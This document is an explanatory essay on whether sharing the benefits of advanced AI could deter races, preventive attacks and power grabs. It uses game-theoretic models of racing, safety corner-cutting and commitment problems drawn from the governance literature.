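# Sharing the benefits of AI to prevent races, conflict and seizures of power

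## What benefit sharing is and what it is supposed to prevent

In AI governance, benefit sharing means giving other people, firms or countries a share of the money advanced AI generates, access to AI systems, or the resources to build them. Many of its advocates want to relieve poverty or stop inequality from widening. Some writers also claim that sharing could keep rivals from racing, attacking one another or seizing power while companies and governments develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

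In the argument for benefit sharing, whoever leads in AI promises the others a share of the gains. If the others believe the promise, they expect a decent outcome even if they neither win nor fight. They then have less to gain from winning or fighting, while trying to do either still takes as many resources and carries as much risk, so fewer parties find it worthwhile. This fails if nobody believes the promise or if the share is small compared with what victory would bring.

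### Three dangers, and who would need a share

An AI race has a leader, the state or firm ahead in development, and at least one laggard, the rival behind it. Either may skimp on safety to save time. The temptation grows with the prize gap, the difference between what a competitor gets by winning and what it gets by losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which describes a prize gap almost as wide as possible. Benefit sharing narrows the gap only if every competitor with a real chance of winning, including the leader, expects a decent share if it loses. A leader that promises its rival a share but expects nothing if the rival overtakes it still has a strong reason to hurry.

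Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that China is currently racing, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American sources, including the technology industry. If they are right, offering Beijing a share of AI's benefits in return for slowing down would achieve little today. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

A laggard can also try to damage the leader's project. Sabotage means covert or open action short of war, such as a cyberattack on a data centre. A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects to be much weaker later. A government might resort to either if it fears that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all others and keep doing so. To prevent sabotage or attack, benefit sharing has to reach the governments that could strike and satisfy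 the people in them who would give the order.

Nobody knows whether AI can produce such a lead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent, and others who think espionage would soon erase any advantage. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, although they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. But Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries may take extreme preventive action against the United States merely because they perceive its AI development as a severe enough threat. A promised share would therefore have to change what adversaries expect,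 whatever the real odds of domination are.

The remaining danger is a power grab, in which a small group illegitimately seizes control of a state or its AI systems. Such a group usually needs helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and a public that tolerates it. People who can count on a share of the benefits under the existing order have something to lose by helping, so the share must go to them. Because they live inside the country, a deal between governments may not benefit them. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, and giving China a share would not reduce that risk.

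### Why a good deal may still fail

Suppose a leader is willing to give up a tenth of its future gains to avoid an attack, and its rival is willing to accept that share in return for not attacking. They may still fight, even if neither lies or misjudges the other's strength. The leader would have to hand over the share after it had grown far stronger, when the rival could no longer force it to. The rival foresees this and attacks while it can.

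This is a commitment problem, in which the parties miss a deal that would benefit both because nobody could hold one of them to it later. The remedy is a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because it will still be in the promiser's interest to keep it when the time comes, or because breaking it will be impossible. Credible commitment is hardest for an actor with a decisive strategic advantage, who by definition has no one left to fear. The breakthrough that makes the gains large enough to share generously could also remove every outside reason to share them.

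### What leaders could share, and why they might

The fullest survey of the options is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It defines benefit sharing as any effort that helps other countries access the economic and wider social gains from AI, or access them sooner. This covers only sharing across borders. The argument about power grabs also depends on sharing within a country, such as a state paying its citizens a dividend from AI profits, so the term has to include domestic sharing too.

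Dennis and colleagues sort what a leader could share by its place in the chain of production:

- **Development resources** are the inputs for building AI: computing power, skilled people, data, and information about training methods. A donor could open a common pool of computing power to outside researchers, for example, or subsidise their use of rented machines.
- **Access to AI** means use of finished systems, through an application, through an interface that other software can call, or through a model that anyone may download. Price matters here. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income in the poorest group of countries.
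- **Financial benefits** are a portion of the money, paid out by companies or collected by governments and passed on through foreign aid or a global fund. Recipients can spend money on anything, so they may value it above a gift in kind of the same worth.

The different forms of benefit sharing complement one another. Donated chips are of little use to a country without engineers, and most forms of access to AI require a reliable internet connection, which about a third of the world's people lack.

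The report gives three motivations for sharing the benefits of AI. The first is economic, and includes growth and better services in low- and middle-income countries as well as some protection for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it sees fit. The third is geopolitical. A leading state might use shared benefits to draw others into common safety standards, temper competition, strengthen collective defences against threats such as cyberattacks and pandemics, or win allies.

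Tempering competition is therefore only one part of one motivation, and Dennis and colleagues give it about a page. They argue, as described above, that a credible share makes "losing" look less bad, so a state may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking the share than by entering a risky winner-takes-all race. They add a serious caveat from earlier modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. If the leader shares AI technology, the laggard moves closer to the front, becomes more likely to win, and may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. They also suggest that an extremely dominant United States might share with competitor states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe, but concede that this would be harder than sharing with friends, for both political and security reasons.

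Two of the general difficulties in the report matter especially for stability. The first is that markets may spread AI's benefits widely without any scheme. That would help the poor but weaken the bargain, because a country behind in AI that already expects cheap access through ordinary trade has no reason to give anything up for it. The second is rich countries' record on foreign aid. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on it, and in 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, spent more than that. Aid is only loosely comparable to a deal with a dangerous rival, where the giver's own safety is at stake, but a government weighing an offer of a share would know that record.

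### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Benefit sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, whereas power sharing gives the receiver control rights or capabilities that change it.

A clear example of benefit sharing is a leading state paying for foreign clinics to use a medical AI service that it runs on its own machines and can monitor or switch off. Patients live longer, but their government is no better able to resist the leading state than before. If the leading state instead let that government veto the release of its most powerful models, it would be sharing power.

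Advanced chips are a borderline case. Dennis and colleagues list computing power among the things a leader could share, and for a country with no AI industry, a modest shipment would mostly mean better local services. But a large shipment of the same kind of chips might let a rival a few months behind close the gap. How to classify chips therefore depends on who receives them and how many, so no list of goods can settle the question in advance. Sharing motivated by self-determination is also hard to classify, because it aims to make the receiving country less dependent on the giver.

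The distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power matters because of the commitment problem. If the giver can cut off a benefit, the receiver has no way to enforce the promise, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if they stop. Power is harder to take back, because a rival with a real veto, or with the means to build its own systems, can defend its share. But by sharing power, the leader gives up part of its lead and may strengthen a competitor that still wants to win.

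### Sharing to buy stability and sharing because people have a claim

The reasons given so far are mostly instrumental, in that they justify sharing by what it prevents. There can also be an intrinsic reason, which is that people have a claim to a share whatever it does for peace. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) offers both kinds. It argues that people whose living standards hold up through automation are less likely to respond in destabilising ways. It also argues that a few firms should not keep enormous profits, because humanity at large will have borne the risks along the way. *Democratising AI* (2023) bases a claim on contribution, arguing that generative AI draws its value from data that people produced over centuries and that a payment acknowledges their labour and creativity.

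Many writers support benefit sharing without arguing that it would promote stability or that it is owed to the recipients. Dennis and colleagues describe the economic and self-determination motives as altruistic, and a donor can share to do good without thinking that the recipient has a right to the help. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the risk that current development will shut billions of people out of AI's benefits, a concern that fits with seeing sharing either as altruism or as a debt.

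The instrumental and intrinsic reasons for sharing benefits favour different recipients. In a bargain, each party compares the offer with its disagreement point, which is what it would get with no deal, and a party with a strong disagreement point can hold out for more. A state that could wreck a data centre is therefore in a better bargaining position than a state with hungry citizens and no leverage, but fairness gives the first state no priority. Different evidence would also refute each reason. If sharing left races and coups exactly as likely as before, the instrumental reason would fail but the intrinsic one would be unaffected.

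### Where the idea came from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability could take over the world, and that this prospect might set off a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues still cite him for both fears. As a remedy, Bostrom proposed that companies pledge early on to give humanity as a whole any profits above some enormous threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year.

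O'Keefe and colleagues developed this idea into the Windfall Clause, in a short paper in December 2019 and a longer report in 2020. A signatory would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world product, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above that. In their example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, owes about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. The pledge is cheap to make early because the firm will probably never have to pay. If the chance of such profits is 1%, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the pledge's expected cost today is about $649 million.

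Stability was a side benefit in this scheme. The paper cites research on unemployment and unrest to suggest that sharing could help preserve social peace. It mentions only once that sharing across borders could "diminish adversarial international competition", in a reply to people who would rather tax the profits. Spread over some ten billion people, $488 billion comes to around $50 each a year. That could do a lot of good in poor countries, but it would hardly persuade a great power to stop racing.

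From 2025 the strategic use of sharing received more attention. GovAI's report treated it as a motive in its own right, and Bostrom returned to the subject with open global investment, a proposal to let people and governments around the world buy shares in the leading AI companies. The same year *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed deterrence instead, with states standing ready to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* responded with a plan based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Patell and Guest likewise want Washington to demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. That assurance may matter more to a frightened government than a promise to share benefits.

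In July 2026 AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The plan would let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so it is closer to power sharing than to benefit sharing. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues saw more immediate promise in sharing safety research. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share ways of preventing this, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

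## How the gap between winning and losing drives a race

A simple model from economics, the Tullock contest, shows how strongly the gap between winning and losing affects a race. Two rivals each decide how much effort to put into developing AI. Effort includes anything they use up or give up to get ahead, such as money, chips or safety tests. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a rival that puts in 30 units against the other's 10 has a 75% chance of winning.

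If the prize gap is G, and one side spends x and the other y, the first side's expected payoff is what it gets by losing, plus G × x/(x + y), minus x. It adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when G × y/(x + y)² = 1. The rivals are alike, so x = y = G/4. Each side spends a quarter of the prize gap, and together they spend half of it. Each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had spent the same, much smaller amount.

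Now suppose the prize is worth V and the winner gives a fraction s of it to the loser. The winner keeps (1 − s)V and the loser gets sV, so the gap is (1 − 2s)V and each side spends (1 − 2s)V/4. If V is 100, each spends 25 when the loser gets nothing and 15 when the loser gets a fifth. The prize is the same size but the two sides waste less competing for it, so each side's expected payoff rises from 25 to 35, and both would sign such a deal before the race if they could trust it.

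A pledge by one side alone has half the effect. If only the first side promises to hand over 20, it gets 80 by winning and 0 by losing, while its rival gets 100 by winning and 20 by losing. The gap is 80 for each side, and each spends 20.

Victory may also bring an advantage that the winner cannot share, such as military superiority. If that is worth D, effort becomes ((1 − 2s)V + D)/4. With V = 100, each side spends:

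| Loser's share of the prize | Effort if D = 0 | Effort if D = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 40 |
| A fifth | 15 | 30 |
| Half | 0 | 15 |

Rivals spend as much when D is 60 and everything divisible is split equally as they do when D is 0 and a fifth of the prize is shared. How far sharing can slow a race therefore depends heavily on how much of the prize is divisible. The model also counts all effort as waste, which overstates the waste when AI spending produces useful medicines or software along the way.

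### Trading safety for speed

The most worrying way to try to win is to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0.

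A team values its own safe success at 1 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Sharing lowers e. In the contest above without D, a loser who receives a fifth of the prize gets 20 against the winner's 80, a quarter as much, so e falls from 1 to 0.75. A loser who receives a third gets half as much as the winner, so e falls to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

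When no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that trims its safety slightly improves its chance of winning but runs more risk if it does win. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Teams that know more behave differently. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but a close second forces it to cut safety to stay ahead. For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

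| What the teams know | e = 1 (loser gets nothing) | e = 0.5 (loser gets a third) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity always helps, but sharing enough of the benefits to remove the danger when teams know little about their standing in the race would leave most of the danger in place when they are well informed. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that publish test scores and study each other's releases know considerably more.

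Extra teams usually make matters worse. With five teams that know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. The winner also has to give away more of the prize to lower e, because there are more losers. To bring e down to 0.5, it would have to give each of the four losers half of what it kept, leaving itself a third of the prize, and the chance of disaster would still be 60%. Extra teams reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

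### When a laggard cuts corners

Sharing the money can lower enmity without changing the rivals' positions in the race, but sharing the technology also changes those positions and can either increase or reduce safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The technology becomes safe at the highest of three levels of knowledge, so a state that expects to reach that level has a reason to wait.

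The laggard cuts corners when enmity is high and its current technology has a decent chance of working. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is slightly behind and can still win, but only by cheating. A runner far behind gives up, and runners who are level have less need to cheat. Under the conditions they analyse most closely, the laggard cuts corners when enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its current technology passes a threshold. A generous share of the benefits could therefore keep a fairly capable laggard from cutting corners.

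Sharing technology with a desperate laggard might lead it to take fewer risks, because once it caught up, it could compete with a safer version. But sharing might also draw a laggard that had given up hope of winning back into the race, as Dennis and colleagues warned. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact meant to control this effect, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up another technology.

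Even sharing safety research, which Rendall and colleagues favour, can increase the danger in this model. In one low-enmity example, both states avoid the most powerful version if each use of it carries slightly more than a 20% risk of disaster. If a discovery cuts that risk to just under 17%, both deploy it at every stage, and the total danger rises. Bitter rivals would have deployed it anyway, so sharing safety research between them is more likely to help. Enmity is the only factor in the model with a consistent effect, and raising it never makes the race safer.

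### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Reassurance about a rival's plans will not stop a government from racing if it would want to race even if it were sure the rival would go slowly.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model such a race in deliberately neutral terms in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Two identical countries choose at the same time between normal development and faster development that neglects risk. Exactly one will build AGI. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse or war.

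Suppose the winner keeps the whole prize of 100, a careful country has a chance x = 0.3 of beating one that accelerates, and each country loses c = 15 if either accelerates. If both are careful, each expects 50. A country that accelerates alone expects 70 − 15 = 55. If its rival accelerates, a country expects 30 − 15 = 15 by staying careful and 50 − 15 = 35 by accelerating too. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 35 when they could have had 50. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever (0.5 − x) times the prize gap exceeds c.

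If the loser gets a fifth of the prize, a country that accelerates alone expects only 47, so it would rather be careful if its rival is careful too. It would still accelerate if its rival did. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both countries are careful and one where both race. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Others call it a trust dilemma, because each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

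In this model, a country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is greater than (0.5 − x) times the prize gap, divided by c. That threshold is 12/15, or 80%, when the loser gets a fifth, and 4/15, or about 27%, when the loser gets two-fifths. Sharing can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma and then reduce the trust required. But with an unshareable advantage of 60, the prisoner's dilemma returns when the loser gets a fifth, and even an equal split requires 80% confidence.

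Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to keep favouring acceleration. Governments that value being first more than they fear the risks are in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that fear the risks more will still race unless each can check what the other is doing and knows that the other shares its fear. The arrangements that would make this possible do not yet exist. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) likewise predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify along with their wider rivalry.

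Repetition often helps rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other later. Abraham and colleagues show that it may help less here because the arrival of AGI ends the game. In the version where each country commits to one speed until then, restraint lasts only if caution benefits countries more than acceleration in the meantime. The closer AGI seems, the larger this advantage must be. With the numbers above and no benefits shared, it must be about 0.6 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 5 if the chance is 50%.

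Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found a similar problem when the final prize is far larger than the income earned along the way. If ignoring safety makes a team one and a half times as fast, and the risk of losing everything is between about 33% and 78%, recklessness spreads even though safe development would be better for everyone. Copying a rival's previous move did not help, but rewarding safe developers by speeding up their work did in several scenarios. This suggests sharing knowledge or staff with developers on condition that they act safely.

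Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma even if no benefits are shared. They accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But a rival facing such an advantage might attack first. A technology able to defeat great powers would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. These dangers make c very large, so each state would prefer that nobody build it.

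In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If racing alone brings 2 and holding back alone brings 0, a state should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine, so even imperfect inspections could be enough. Abraham and colleagues' model yields the same result when c is large, so the disagreement is about how dangerous the race is and, more practically, whether the people in charge believe it is dangerous. If they do, inspection matters more than sharing the benefits. Otherwise, reassurance alone will fail, and sharing has to narrow the gap between winning and losing first.

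### States that want to stay ahead, or fear falling behind

Many scholars of international relations would object that states care about relative gains. A government may prefer a smaller economy that is ahead of its rival's to a larger one that is behind. Suppose each side judges an outcome by its own payoff minus half its rival's. With V = 100 and D = 0, this concern widens the gap between winning and losing from 100 to 150 and raises effort from 25 to 37.5. Giving the loser a one-fifth share still cuts effort by 40%, to 22.5.

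The objection is decisive only if each side cares about nothing but the difference between them. In that case, whatever one side gains the other loses, and no deal would satisfy both. Few governments are likely to be that single-minded when the race might also destroy them. But even a moderate concern with rank gives more weight to D, which sharing cannot change.

A related objection is that racers fear their rival's power more than they want its profits. In the contest model, fear and greed have the same effect on effort. A state that expects to be 60 worse off under a dominant rival spends as much as one that expects to gain 60 by dominating. But money may not reassure a state that fears for its survival. In principle, the loser could take more than half the money as compensation. With V = 100 and D = 60, an 80% share closes the gap entirely, and with V = 1,000, a 53% share would be enough.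 This assumes that money can compensate for a threat to survival, and that a winner with overwhelming power would keep paying.

Katzke and Futerman show how fear of a rival can override caution. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because that seems less risky. Some states may be even more afraid and prefer a shared disaster to a rival's victory. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues leave out such cases, so the finding that lower enmity always helps has not been shown to hold for them.

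Public statements mention both ambition and fear. According to Abraham and colleagues, the White House's AI plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin called 60-hour weeks necessary to win the race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". The Trump line that Rendall and colleagues quoted in 2026 mentions no gain beyond victory itself. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, since a company or politician seeking public money has good reason to talk about security. Taken at face value, though, they suggest that the people racing see a large gap between winning and losing (D).

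The gap between winning and losing may be smaller than assumed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether winning would allow complete domination of the losers. If it would not, persuading governments of this would slow the race without anyone paying anything.

### Pledges that might speed up a race

The Windfall Clause should shrink the prize for winning the race, but *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a March 2023 post by Larks on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it could enlarge the prize for the chief executive, who decides how fast the company moves. Chief executives normally own only part of their company's profits. Under the clause they might also control where the donated money goes, and could spend it on political causes they care about.

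A commenter on the post illustrated this with numbers, in a summary that Larks endorsed. Without the clause, an executive who owns 10% of a company gets 10% of its profits. If the company gives away half its profits, the executive keeps 5% and directs another 50% to charity. With these numbers, the clause makes winning more attractive to any executive who values directing a dollar to charity more than keeping ten cents. Rival executives would see a competitor spending trillions on causes they may oppose, and would get less from any shares they held in the winning company.

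This argument concerns control of the money. A related worry is that a pledge makes winning feel virtuous, so a team expecting to donate its winnings to humanity thinks it has a duty to come first. This would affect effort in the same way, because anything that makes winning more attractive widens the gap between winning and losing.

Larks proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. That would address both worries, because executives couldn't choose where the money went and it would do the same good whichever company won. Another commenter replied that the original proposal already sent the money to a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that no company known to have made such a pledge had set up a legally binding trust, and that management would probably have great influence over the design of one.

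*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the extended model, companies benefit from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of scenarios, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to leave after learning each other's capabilities. But a clause that benefits a company can still give its chief executive the wrong incentive.

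In the contest model, pledging money to outsiders also favors a rival that pledges nothing. Suppose one company pledges a fifth of a prize of 100 to charities that neither company cares about, and its rival makes no pledge. The first company's gap between winning and losing falls to 80, while the rival's stays at 100. The first company then spends about 20 and the rival about 25, so the rival wins 56% of the time. If the first company pledged the same 20 to its rival instead, both gaps would be 80, so both would spend 20 and have an even chance of winning.

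## How a promised share can avert a preventive attack

A state that is behind in the AI race and expects to lose may try to stop the race by force. Whether promising it a share of AI's benefits would prevent this depends on why states go to war even though war destroys things they could have divided.

### Why war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two states bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight a war that gives it an even chance of taking everything. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

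More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A a fraction a of what is at stake and cost B a fraction b. Both sides then prefer peace to war whenever A's share of the prize, x, satisfies

p − a < x < p + b

This bargaining range is a + b wide. As long as war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling, both sides will prefer some deal to war. Unequal strength shifts the range but does not eliminate it. If A had an 80% chance of winning the $100, it would insist on more than $60, and B would accept any amount above $0.

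The range of deals that both states prefer to war, as a share of the prize, depends on how costly war is relative to the prize. If the states were bargaining over $1,000 instead of $100 and war still cost each of them $20, the range would shrink from 40% of the prize to 4%. They could still reach a deal, but a small misjudgement could make them miss it. AI could shrink this share if it greatly enlarged the prize without making war more destructive.

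Fearon gives three reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. If both states feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Talking does not solve this, because a weak state would also claim to be strong. Another is that some prizes may be impossible to divide, though Fearon finds this less convincing because states can usually make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere.

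The third reason is the commitment problem. Fearon argues that decline leads a state to start a preventive war only if it cannot trust the rising state's promises, because the rising state has strong reason to offer concessions to avoid war while it is still weak. This corrects the usual account, which treats decline alone as the cause.

### Why a fast shift in power leads to war

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out when this happens. It assumes that both sides know everything relevant, so neither can bluff or misjudge the other. New value arrives in every period, and either side can fight to secure an expected share of all present and future value, but fighting destroys some of it. To keep the peace, the rising side must offer the other side at least as much as that side could expect to win by fighting now.

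The rising side can hand over everything that exists today, but it can't credibly promise that once it is stronger it will accept less than it could then get by fighting. If today's value plus the share of future value it can credibly promise is less than the weakening side could win by fighting now, the weakening side attacks.

In one version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of all value, and power shifts once, increasing the rising side's chance of victory by Δ. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a tenth of all value, a shift of more than 11 percentage points causes it. If war would destroy 30%, the shift must exceed 43 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. The prospect of a very destructive war, such as a nuclear one, can therefore keep the peace even when promises are worthless.

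Better information can make this kind of war more likely. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which at first made concessions because it was unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they understood his aims and less willing to accommodate him.

Some writers hope that openness will prevent a conflict over AI. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Such a race could help if the states would otherwise fight because of a misjudgement. But if the leader really is about to become dominant, transparency would show the laggard that it has to attack soon, and a faster race would make the shift in power more abrupt.

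### How large a share would prevent an attack

Suppose a leader and a laggard divide one unit of value in each period, and each counts a unit next period as worth 0.9 of a unit now. All present and future value is worth 10 units today, 9 of which come after the current period. The laggard has an even chance of winning a war now and would lose 1 unit by fighting. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units to the laggard.

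From the next period on, the leader will be so strong that nobody can force it to share. If it cannot guarantee the laggard a share in later periods, the most it can offer is all of today's unit. Peace is then worth at most 1 to the laggard, so the laggard attacks.

Suppose the laggard receives half of today's unit and a guaranteed share, g, of the value in every later period. Peace is then worth 0.5 + 9g to the laggard, which matches the 4 it could expect from war when g is about 0.39. At that share, the leader keeps the remaining 6. If fighting would cost the leader 1 as well, it could also expect only 4 from war, so it should be willing to guarantee any share up to about 0.61. Both sides would prefer a share between 0.39 and 0.61 to war, so the only obstacle is guaranteeing it.

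The guarantee is necessary because power shifts so suddenly. Suppose instead that the leader's chance of winning a war rises by 6 percentage points each period, and that the leader never gives the laggard more than it must to prevent an attack. An attack next period will still be worth 3.4 to the laggard, so the laggard can count on getting that much, which is worth 3.06 today. An attack today is worth 4, and the leader can make up the difference of 0.94 from today's unit, so peace holds without a guarantee. If the leader's chance rose by 10 points each period, it would have to give 1.3 today, which is more than the one unit available.

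AI might also make the future much richer than the present. Suppose it multiplies the value in every later period by ten. How large a share the laggard then needs depends on what a war would do to that growth:

| Value in each later period if there is peace | Value in each later period if there is war | What attacking is worth | Share the laggard needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 39% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4% |
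| 10 | 10, but ten periods late | 18.1 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 44.5 | 49% |

AI growth reduces the share needed to prevent an attack only if war would forfeit that growth. In that case, the laggard is choosing between half of a poor world and a small share of a rich one, and 4% is enough. If the victor would get the growth too, the laggard needs almost half, more than it needed when AI added nothing, because the loss from fighting, still 1, is now tiny compared with what it could win.

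A war that killed the engineers and wrecked the factories that make advanced chips might destroy most of the growth expected from AI, while a quick operation that captured a trained model and the machines to run it might sacrifice very little. Advocates of benefit sharing who argue that AI will create plenty for everyone implicitly assume a war closer to the first kind.

The example also assumes that a war settles who gets the future benefits. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise theories like Powell's for not explaining how fighting could solve a commitment problem unless it wipes out one side. A strike on data centres would probably only delay the leader, which could rebuild and become dominant later.

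Suppose again that there is no growth, and that a strike would lose the laggard 1 unit but have an even chance of delaying the shift by ten periods, during which the laggard would keep getting half. The strike would be worth about 0.97 units in total to the laggard, so the leader could prevent it by handing over today's unit, without any guarantee. But if the strike lost the laggard only 0.1 units, as a covert cyberattack might, it would be worth about 1.87, and the laggard would need a guaranteed share of about 15%. Promises are therefore most useful against attacks that are decisive or that lose the attacker little.

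### How likely is a preventive attack?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's analysis to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it, especially because of commitment problems. Katzke and Futerman also worry about such a war, though their argument against racing only requires its probability to be more than negligible.

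*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples of preventive attacks considered in the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

But the United States attacked neither country, and both built the bomb. In China's case, one explanation is that Washington did not expect a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power much and had no good way to attack. If so, the case fits Powell's theory, which predicts peace when the shift in power is small or war would be too damaging. The case is evidence that governments consider preventive attacks, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if they expected a rival to dominate them.

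*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) makes the most detailed case that an attack is unlikely. It draws on research about nuclear proliferation and preventive war, examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to war, and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms.

RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes the four variables on which its analysis rests:

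- what kind of shift in the balance of power a state expects
- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, including conflict in the form of excessive demands once the rival is stronger

A promised share mainly affects the last of these, by giving the laggard a reason to expect tolerable treatment. The others depend on technology and military planning. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a laggard may think it has time to catch up. Developers can also disperse and harden their data centres. In the example without growth, raising the cost of an attack from 1 to 3 cuts the share the laggard needs from 39% to about 17%, so protecting data centres can replace part of the promised share.

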